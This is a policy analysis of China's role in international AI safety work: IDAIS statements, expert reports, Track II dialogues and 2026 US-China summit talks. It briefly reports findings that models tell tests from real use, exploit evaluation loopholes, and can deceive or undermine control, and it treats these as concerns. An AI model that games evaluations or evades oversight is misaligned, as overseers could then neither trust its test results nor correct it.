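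China's planned AI legislation should be a better test of CnAISDA's influence at home. On 3 November 2026 an NDRC official said that the government was speeding up work on it and would set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Developers and operators would also have to disclose risks, incidents and security flaws, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Giving a CnAISDA member the right to test powerful models before release, or to receive the incident reports, would be strong evidence that the group has such influence. The sceptics' view would gain support if lawmakers left the work to the CAC and added only more tests of political content.

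Even if China passed a favourable law, Xi's speech or the incidents of 2026 might have done more to bring it about than the association did. To show that CnAISDA made a difference, researchers would need to find a proposal that its members developed together and that regulators later adopted. The maturity model presented in July 2026 is one candidate, if TC260 turns it into a standard. If the government gave CnAISDA a budget and a permanent staff, that would also suggest it wanted more than a seat at foreign meetings.

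## Joint statements and reports by Chinese and foreign scientists

Chinese scientists were writing joint texts with foreign colleagues well before CnAISDA existed. The best known come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of small meetings whose participants have signed five statements about the dangers of advanced AI since October 2023. Many of the same people also help write longer technical reports. These texts show that senior Chinese and Western scientists agree on a good deal, but it is much harder to establish whether the texts changed what governments or companies did.

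### How an IDAIS statement comes about

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua founded the series with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, organised the first meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and Britain's Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has supported the dialogues since. The forum began as a project within FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. It takes no money from corporate AI labs, which makes it easier for participants to call for limits on those companies.

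The guests are mostly computer scientists, along with experts on law and governance and a few people from companies. They usually discuss a particular danger, agree on a text within a day or two, and present it to people with more power. In Beijing in March 2024, they finished the statement on the first day and met senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' own account, describes the officials as enthusiastic but doesn't name them. In Venice that September, the audience included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

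Dozens of people can't settle many hard questions in two days, so the organisers presumably prepare much of the text beforehand. The short time also favours requests that nobody in the room strongly opposes. But IDAIS signatories at least have the chance to object to a sentence and hear the answer, which is an advantage over an open letter that people can sign without ever talking to one another.

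The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai had two Chinese partners, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Both belong to CnAISDA, so by then the series had hosts with a semi-official role.

### The five statements compared

The signatory counts below cover people who worked at institutions in China. The counts come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, which omits Zhang Ya-Qin from the Venice list. The organisers' other list and the table both include him.

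| Meeting | Main risk | Main requests | Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated research and governance, with a third of AI research budgets for safety | 4: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks from AGI | Red lines that no AI system may cross | 13, including Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun, Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance |
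| Venice, September 2024 | Global risks from AGI | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification | 12, including Tang Jie of Zhipu and two researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people and escapes their control | Safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines, systems designed to be safe | 15, including two people from CAICT and a co-founder of the AI company StepFun |
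| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors | Tests before release, delayed release, access controls, screening of DNA orders | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among them |

The group of Chinese signatories grew and came to include more people with ties to industry and the state. For example, Wei Kai, who signed in Shanghai, heads the AI institute of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Few employees of Western companies signed, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic was the only one from a leading American developer to sign any of the first four statements.

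Demands on developers became firmer between the Oxford and Venice meetings. In CHAI's press release for the first meeting, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Bengio asked developers to demonstrate safety before training and deploying a system. Russell added that those who can't do so "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Yao spoke more vaguely of working together as a global community, and Zhang Ya-Qin called for heavy investment in safety research. Eleven months later in Venice, Chinese scientists signed a statement with a demand much like Russell's. The statement, published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, says that developers of frontier AI must show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing.

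The signatories in Venice also wanted countries to enforce safety measures together, for example by denying market access to those that ignore global standards. A developer in China or the United States could then no longer excuse a dangerous release by saying a foreign rival would do the same. Enforcement is the weak point, since both countries would have to trust an outside judgment about their own most valuable companies. That is presumably why the scientists also asked for research on verification, meaning ways to check safety claims without trusting whoever makes them.

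### From red lines to systems that crossed them

In Beijing the scientists wanted to prohibit AI that can copy or improve itself on its own, seek power, or deceive its creators, as well as AI that enables people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. These were mostly warnings about the future. Sixteen months later in Shanghai, the signatories said that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at control, and gave examples. By April 2026 they were describing AI that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

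The Beijing statement therefore already included the cyber and biological dangers in the London statement. By the time of the London statement, the scientists believed that at least some of the abilities they had asked the world to forbid had already been built by developers.

The requests changed accordingly. A prohibition on AI that can carry out cyberattacks has an obvious difficulty, because the ability to find a flaw is equally useful to the engineer who wants to fix it. In London the scientists proposed a sequence instead:

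1. Governments and developers agree on thresholds of hacking ability.
2. A model that reaches a threshold goes through tests before its release, and the developer delays wider release if necessary.
3. Trusted defenders get early access, so that they can repair the flaws the model finds.
4. After release, the developer checks users' identities and watches for misuse.

They wanted a legal compact to govern the thresholds because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. For biology, they asked for similar early access for authorities, mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and the removal of the most dangerous knowledge from training data. They called this filtering one of the few possible safeguards for open-weight models, though not a lasting one.

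The London statement predicted that, on current trends, people with minimal resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of a state within a year. Zhipu's decision that August to delay GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability suggests that the signatories were right to worry. But a model's test score doesn't show that criminals have used it to do what an intelligence agency can do, so the forecast remains open until April 2027.

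Non-state actors are a convenient subject for a joint Chinese-American statement, since neither government wants criminals to shut down its hospitals. The signatories did not ask states to give up their own AI-enabled cyberattacks. This probably made the statement easier to sign and to present to officials, but it left out some of the most capable attackers.

The London statement would nevertheless burden Chinese industry more than the pause letter of 2023 would have, because the signatories singled out open-weight releases, which most leading Chinese developers favour, as especially in need of delay. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin don't run model companies, so they would not be restricted themselves. Still, Chinese scientists' support for a limit that falls largely on Chinese companies is better evidence of conviction than their support for one that falls on OpenAI.

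The English and Chinese versions of the London statement, both published in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), differ in places. Some damage from cyberattacks is "now likely" in the English but hard to avoid in the official Chinese translation. The English version puts trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the Chinese version puts the figures at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These look like slips in a text that Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) says the participants drafted and signed over three days. They don't affect the recommendations, but they are a reason not to read too much into a single word.

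### Echoes in Chinese policy

Zhang Ya-Qin believes the statements have had a large effect. He said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, "including China", have used them as a reference in making policies and regulations. He is well placed to know, but he is also a founder of the series, and he gave no example of a policy that drew on them.

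The Beijing red lines resemble the warnings about deceptive and self-copying AI in TC260's requirements for chatbots, but this doesn't show that the scientists influenced the requirements, which TC260 published in February 2024, a month before the Beijing meeting. The drafters and the scientists probably took these concerns from the same international literature. Later Chinese documents that mention self-copying or power-seeking AI are therefore weak evidence that anyone in government had the IDAIS statement in mind.

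The "early warning thresholds" in CnAISDA's six-point initiative are a closer match. Such thresholds were discussed in Venice five months earlier, and Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng, the main advisers behind CnAISDA, all signed the Venice statement. They probably brought the idea home, although the thresholds appear only in the initiative's English version, which is for foreign readers.

The scientists in Venice described AI safety as a "global public good" and gave this as a reason to hold developers to common safety standards. Dong Ting of Tsinghua reported in 2025 that China was using the same idea to challenge Western dominance of AI governance. Either the wording spread or the two groups arrived at it separately. The phrase can support very different policies, since a diplomat can also use it to argue against American export controls.

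Signing a joint statement may do little to bind the signer's institution. In July 2025 Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT signed the Shanghai statement, which treated AI that undermines human control as a present problem. Four months later CAICT still gave loss of control a medium-low priority. Wei also chairs the general working group of CAICT's AI Industry Alliance, whose revised safety pledge came out in the same month as the Shanghai statement but set no red lines. The pledge's drafters may have finished before the scientists met, so the lack of red lines is only modest evidence that the meeting had no influence.

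Version 3.0 of TC260's framework, from September 2026, comes closest to the demand for global red lines. It calls for research into agreed rules on catastrophic risks, which is a much smaller step than adopting such rules. By then, TC260 also had Xi's speech and that summer's incidents to respond to.

The London signatories wanted countries, above all China and the United States, to share information about AI-enabled attacks. In September 2026 American officials wanted to talk with China about cooperating to monitor such attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. But the officials suggested that AI labs in both countries should "police themselves", whereas the scientists had asked for a legal compact. Both governments had reason enough to discuss the subject regardless of the statement, because models were finding serious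 flaws in widely used software.

### Company commitments

Zhipu has the longest record of taking part in the dialogues. Its chief executive signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, two months before the company joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and its chief scientist signed the Venice statement that September. The dialogues may have made the company more willing to commit itself. It may equally have accepted both invitations because it was already interested in safety, or in looking safe to foreign customers. ByteDance's head of research also signed the Beijing statement, but the company was not among the first signatories in Seoul.

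Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 looks much like the London sequence, but the delay was short and not required by law, and the safeguards were weak. Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data, which resembles the filtering that the London signatories recommended for biology. Neither company is known to have cited the statement as its reason.

The organisers have not reported any joint experiment resulting from the five statements. The closest thing to shared technical work is a visit in March 2026, when Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI for a seminar with Yao and other experts.

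### China's part in the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* as a shared scientific basis for policy. The report summarises published research and doesn't recommend policies, so Chinese and Western experts can contribute without agreeing on what governments should do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced the second edition in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts.

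China is one of 29 countries that nominated members of the expert advisory panel for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The United States is not on that list. The report lists Zeng Yi among its authors, apparently as a panel member. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are senior advisers, and the writing group includes Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. Singer's research is a main source of outside knowledge about CnAISDA.

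The panel gives technical feedback, but the writers, most of whom work at Western institutions, decide on the content. The British government's AI institute provides much of the secretariat. China's nomination therefore shows that its government was willing to be associated with the project, not that it endorses the findings. Bengio and colleagues state that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that support it.

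The focus has shifted towards the dangers that Fu Ying classed at the level of frontier development. For the second edition, the team dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI capabilities, though it kept fraud and job losses. The team found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers might miss dangerous abilities. TC260 described a similar problem seven months later, but it cited industry reports, so its drafters may not have learned of the problem from the scientists.

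Chinese companies were less involved in 2026 than before. Zhipu was among the industry reviewers of the first edition in January 2025, but no Chinese company reviewed the second, although Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did. This is a gap in a report meant to establish common facts, because Chinese developers know things about their models that outside scientists can't find in published papers.

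### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) lists research problems that scientists from rival countries think deserve more work. For the first edition, a committee of eight, including Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, wrote a draft and sent it to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. More than 100 participants from 11 countries then commented in person and in writing. The document groups the problems into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling them once they are in use. It does not cover policy research.

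They also tried to identify research that competitors could share without giving up an advantage. They pointed out that Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but collaborate on aviation safety information and standards, since a crash is bad for both. In AI, the equivalent might be a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. A company could publish the method without revealing how to build a better product.

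The comparison is weaker for hacking and biology. A good test of whether a model can hack into a power station contains information useful to an attacker, whereas a report on a faulty aircraft door is of little use to anyone planning harm. Scientists can probably share the result of such a test, and perhaps the threshold for concern, more safely than the test itself.

Singapore is a useful meeting place. A month after the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, a researcher from the academy contributed to the Consensus alongside employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Chinese contributors came from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia, but none came from a large Chinese AI company.

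That changed in 2026, when the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), listed contributors from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, along with two from CAICT. Five of the 14 steering committee members were Chinese: Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou Bowen and Brian Tse of Concordia. All contributors took part as individuals, so their employers, such as Alibaba, have not accepted any obligation.

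The new edition followed a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, and its priorities are more urgent. Casper and Mindermann added society's resilience as a fourth area because they judged that preventing harm at the source was no longer enough. They called for research on growing misuse, on open-weight models that are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and on AI that resists oversight. The contributors set out ten principles in a companion text on agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs, recording what it does and making sure people can interrupt it.

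For open-weight models, the 2026 Consensus recommended that developers test what a model can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm, and that they filter dangerous material from the training data. Both ideas reappeared four months later in the framework that Concordia wrote with Zhipu. Oskar Galeev of Concordia was a lead writer of the Consensus and a main author of the framework, which makes the connection between the joint scientific text and guidance for Chinese developers fairly clear. It is hard to say whether the Singapore meeting shaped the framework or Concordia took the same ideas to both.

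Existing rules probably influenced the principles for agents more than the principles influenced the rules. The CAC and other Chinese bodies issued their guidelines on agents in the same month as the Singapore meeting, before the contributors had published anything. The companion text also discusses Chinese policy alongside that of the United States, the European Union and Singapore.

Casper and Mindermann write that methods that already existed could have prevented many recent incidents, so better science won't help much unless developers have stronger reasons to use it. This applies to both Chinese and American companies, and it probably best explains why these texts have had so little visible effect.

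### The World Internet Conference report and AIR Net

Zeng Yi has also worked with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge. The two led a report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China and best known for its annual meeting in Wuzhen. The contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax, Tencent and CAICT, and foreign academics such as Wendy Hall of Southampton. No American AI developer took part. Apart from Zeng's own team, everyone in the writing group came from the conference organisation or the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences.

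The text reads accordingly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues want the United Nations to be the centre of AI governance, use the official Chinese phrase "a community with a shared future for humankind", and criticise export controls and "technological blockades". Few of the American participants in the Singapore meetings would have been comfortable signing that. But the proposals in the appendix are more specific than those of most Chinese diplomatic documents:

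- regular joint tests of what the most advanced models can do
- a system for reporting dangerous models across borders, partly inspired by the duty to notify other countries of a nuclear accident
- emergency procedures under which countries could halt a risky experiment, stop a model's deployment or freeze financial flows

The last of these is more intrusive than anything in the London statement, because someone would need the authority to order a laboratory in Shanghai or San Francisco to stop. Zeng and colleagues suggest the World Health Organization's emergency committees as a model, but those committees can only advise governments, and a developer racing its competitors would have strong reasons to ignore advice.

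The UN has not adopted these proposals, and its members may have other priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that in six months of consultations before the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI governance, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Safety proposals at the UN therefore need the support of governments that mostly want something else from it. The World Internet Conference's plan to publish annual reports on frontier AI safety is a more likely result of the work that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh began, though even that connection is a guess.

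In November 2025 the pair also launched the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance, or AIR Net, under an alliance of scientific organisations linked to China's Belt and Road programme. The network's members include researchers from Brazil, Russia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, whose scientists seldom appear in the IDAIS lists. The members plan to meet regularly, do research together and publish scientific reports.

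AIR Net's founding statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), is much blander than anything from IDAIS. It gives researchers four roles, as scientific pioneers, guardians of ethics, participants in policy and guides for the public, and asks them to report ethical risks promptly. It sets no red lines or thresholds and would not require companies to change anything. AIR Net's value will depend on the promised research. If its members ran the same safety test in Beijing, Brasília and Cambridge and published the results, they would achieve something that none of the statements has.

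### Scientific forums in China

Foreign scientists also reach larger Chinese audiences at public conferences. Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue all signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025 and spoke that month at CnAISDA's session of the World AI Conference. Closed dialogues and public events can reinforce each other, because the scientists have already agreed on their main concerns before they speak to officials and companies.

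Concordia's safety forums at the same conference, in 2024 and 2026, were mainly places for such meetings. The 2026 forum produced no known joint commitment. Concordia launched a new version of its risk monitor at that year's conference, but this was its own project.

The BAAI conference of June 2024 more plausibly made a difference, because Max Tegmark's remarks there set off the public discussion of a Chinese AI safety institute. Even so, he at most helped promote an idea already familiar from Britain and the United States.

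### A small circle of participants

The same few people from China appear again and again in these texts.

| | IDAIS, 2023–2025 | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Singapore Consensus | AIR Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | All four statements | Senior adviser | Steering committee in 2026 | None |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | All four statements | Senior adviser | Planning or steering committee in both years | None |
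| Xue Lan | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | None | Planning or steering committee in both years | Advisory board |
| Zeng Yi | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | Apparently on the advisory panel | Contributor in 2025 | Co-chair |
| Brian Tse | Shanghai | None | Contributor in 2025, steering committee in 2026 | Member |

Scientists who have argued over several texts together know what the others mean by a word such as "control", and can call each other when something goes wrong. But because the same people contribute to several texts, agreement between the texts is not independent evidence of agreement among Chinese scientists. Yao, for example, signed an IDAIS statement, advised Bengio's report and helped to steer the Singapore Consensus. His involvement in all three is evidence of only one person's opinion, though an influential one.

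Few of the people involved in these statements and reports also decide whether to release a model. Nobody from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI signed any of the first four IDAIS statements or contributed to either Singapore Consensus, the World Internet Conference report or AIR Net. Moonshot still decided to filter its training data, which suggests that a company can restrain itself without sending anyone to these meetings.

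## From expert dialogues to talks between governments

Joint statements by scientists do not commit their governments to anything. Only officials can make such commitments, and Chinese and American officials rarely met to discuss AI before 2026. Meanwhile, experts kept talking unofficially, mainly about AI and war.

### Why governments tolerate Track II

In a Track II dialogue, an institute on each side invites experts and former officials to talk in private, often in a third country. They can discuss subjects too sensitive for diplomats because nothing they say is a government's position. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the dialogue between Tsinghua and Brookings, said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that these talks appeal to governments because they have "total deniability" and can adopt the ideas they like and reject the rest. He added that officials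 lack the time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study of every question.

Deniability also makes the talks easy to ignore. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, calls Track II talks valuable but sees no substitute for direct contact between governments.

These experts can be closer to power than the word "unofficial" suggests. Tsinghua's participants come through the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which Fu Ying chaired when the dialogue began. CISS also does commissioned research for the ministries of foreign affairs, science and finance, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). Colin Kahl, who heads the American team, used to run policy at the Pentagon. Each government can therefore learn a good deal about what the other might accept,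 without asking it directly.

### The Tsinghua-Brookings dialogue

The dialogue grew out of a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, where Brookings approached Fu about regular talks. The first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, one of the dialogue's founders, recalled the worries of the time in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had shown how fast AI was improving, and people in both capitals were talking about an arms race. If each country builds AI weapons because it fears the other's, they may end up in a war neither wanted.

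The Berggruen and Minderoo foundations have funded the meetings. The teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese team draws on a pool of more than 20 experts, who also meet among themselves.

The participants published nothing for the first few years, which took some pressure off their discussions. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it thought AI could fail. Meserole considers the memos among the most useful things they did. They made it harder for either side to believe that the other didn't understand the dangers. A country that believes this about its rival will expect the rival to deploy AI recklessly, and may cut corners on safety to keep up.

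The teams also played through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, wrote scenarios in which the country with the malfunctioning weapon could have been either China or the United States. When they met in person, Chinese and American players played on mixed teams. The scenarios included AI-enabled disinformation, accidents with conventional weapons, and the use of AI in a nuclear crisis. Schneider found it revealing that the two sides proposed different scenarios, since each chose the dangers that worried it most.

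According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, from spring 2024, the teams had agreed that AI weapons should comply with international law, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. They had also agreed that people should supervise these weapons and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Members of both teams have also written papers for Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

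Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said that tension between the two countries had restricted progress and that the talks became harder whenever new sanctions came out.

### Two glossaries of AI terms

The participants noticed early on that they lacked shared definitions of important terms. Xiao took encouragement from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. To move faster, each AI team wrote its own glossary, using government documents where it could, so that readers could compare the two.

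The American team published Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) that August and has added to it twice. At the 12th round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). At a public discussion in January 2025, Dong Ting of CISS said the work was also about "understanding why we define things differently" (Xu, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, 2025).

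The table paraphrases three entries. The Chinese definitions come from Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and, for loss of control, its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself | A system does not pursue the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |
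| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator could override it | "Unacceptable" if it is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve; otherwise a subject for regulation |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and use tested weapons they have trained on | Not an official military term; understood as human confirmation at critical points, such as before a strike |

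The American and Chinese experts define loss of control differently. The American experts use the term only when people can't direct or oversee a system. The Chinese experts use it whenever a system doesn't do what people intended, even if they can switch it off at once. They would include an AI purchasing agent that orders the wrong goods because someone specified its goal badly. They also include terrorists' use of AI to learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which most foreign experts would call misuse.

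Suppose the two governments promised to warn each other of any serious loss of control. Chinese officials might expect a call about a faulty factory system, while American officials might expect one about an AI that had escaped its operators. Each side could then accuse the other of breaking its promise. Negotiators who had read both glossaries would know to list the events the promise covers.

American definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. In the American glossary, an event that permanently harmed a fifth of the world's population would count as an existential risk, although most people use the term for threats to human survival.

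### Talks with Europeans and a meeting on Capitol Hill

In 2024 and 2025, CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, held four dialogues between Chinese and European experts. In one scenario, software that advises military commanders mistakes a civilian ship for a threat. The participants blamed flawed training data and the lack of agreed procedures for contacting other countries after such an incident. In another scenario, about AI weapons on land, they discussed who should answer for unintended harm: the people who built the system, operated it or supervised its use.

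Their most striking recommendation was to slow down some AI-assisted decisions. An officer with only seconds to decide is likely to accept whatever the software recommends. But speed is a main reason for buying such software, and few commanders would give it up unless their opponents did the same, so the proposal probably needs an agreement between governments. The participants wanted defence and foreign-policy officials to observe future rounds, which suggests that their own influence on policy was weaker than they hoped.

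Chinese and American scholars took a more public approach on 30 April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a meeting on Capitol Hill with Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Max Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. All four considered uncontrollable AI plausible and said current assessments may underestimate the risk, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), an account from Xue's own institute. Xue proposed "safe zones" in which researchers from both countries could develop safety technology, recognise each other's standards and monitor risks together.

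The agreement was no surprise, since Zeng and Tegmark had been giving such warnings for years. Sanders sits with the opposition, so he could not promise anything for the Trump administration. The meeting was probably useful mainly because it let American politicians and voters hear these worries directly from Chinese scientists.

### From Geneva to the White House

Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue on AI in November 2023. Their officials met for it only once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They made no decisions and issued no joint statement, although both governments expressed satisfaction, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

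American accounts of the meeting are more critical. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, called the meeting "shambolic".

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

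Official talks then stopped. After Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would keep cooperating on AI, as Sun Chenghao of CISS points out in the report by Xiao and colleagues. But they held no formal discussion of the risks until Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026.

China's foreign ministry announced after that visit that the presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The US government issued no matching statement at first, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described planned talks on AI "protocols" as one of the visit's three most important achievements. In an interview quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, he said the aim was "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".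 That aim is hard to reconcile with open weights, so Chinese officials could reasonably interpret it as a request that Chinese companies stop publishing their best models.

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. Shortly before they began, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 event in North Carolina, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

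On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the two sides might meet again in two months. He added that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he gave no details (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

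Xi visited the White House four days later. He urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy write in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on an AI safety channel. Both accounts can be right if the leaders agreed in principle but signed nothing.

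The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". AI scientists reserve the new term for systems far more capable than people, but the administration seems to use it for AI in general. This choice was unhelpful after all the work on glossaries, because a promise about "super intelligence" could apply to an ordinary chatbot or only to the most powerful systems.

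### What the leaders said in Shenzhen, and what they wrote down

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some guardrails were needed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a report by a news aggregator, adds that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. In its account of the meeting, quoted in Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

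Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

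The only public evidence for the military agreement is therefore one American official's word. He may well be right, since both countries' policies already call for some human judgment over weapons. It is less clear what the two governments agreed to. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which is a much weaker limit. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved, but those approvals would probably not meet the American experts' test of an informed, conscious decision. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

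The Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the meeting. In the same interview, Bessent said an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the military agreement in writing.

### Did experts bring about the nuclear statement?

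The Lima statement is the best evidence of Track II's influence. The Tsinghua and Brookings teams had reached its conclusion on nuclear weapons before the Geneva talks, and the two presidents endorsed it half a year after those talks. At the Brookings event in January 2025, Kahl said the participants were proud of this. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the dialogue, went further, crediting the progress to the publication of the glossary.

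Forrest's version is doubtful, because the teams had agreed on the principle months before either glossary appeared. The broader claim is also hard to prove. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, when Kahl was still the Pentagon's policy chief, the American government had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" on nuclear decisions. The American experts may therefore have taken the idea from their government. AI Safety in China credits the official meeting in Geneva instead.

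Washington lacked China's agreement. The dialogue may have helped secure it by showing American officials that Beijing might accept the principle and by letting Chinese experts explain it at home. This is plausible given who took part, but the evidence is the timing and the participants' own accounts. A statement from a Chinese or American negotiator that the experts' work had changed the text would be stronger evidence.

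### The incident channel

Incident notification has even more possible sources. Three weeks after the Geneva talks, Ruhl (2024) proposed a hotline in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University both called for ways to communicate about AI incidents in May 2026. On 3 September, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) suggested starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Bessent announced the American proposal 17 days later. So many people had asked for much the same thing that nobody can fairly claim to have caused the proposal, though the Chinese articles at least gave Washington a sign that the idea might be welcome.

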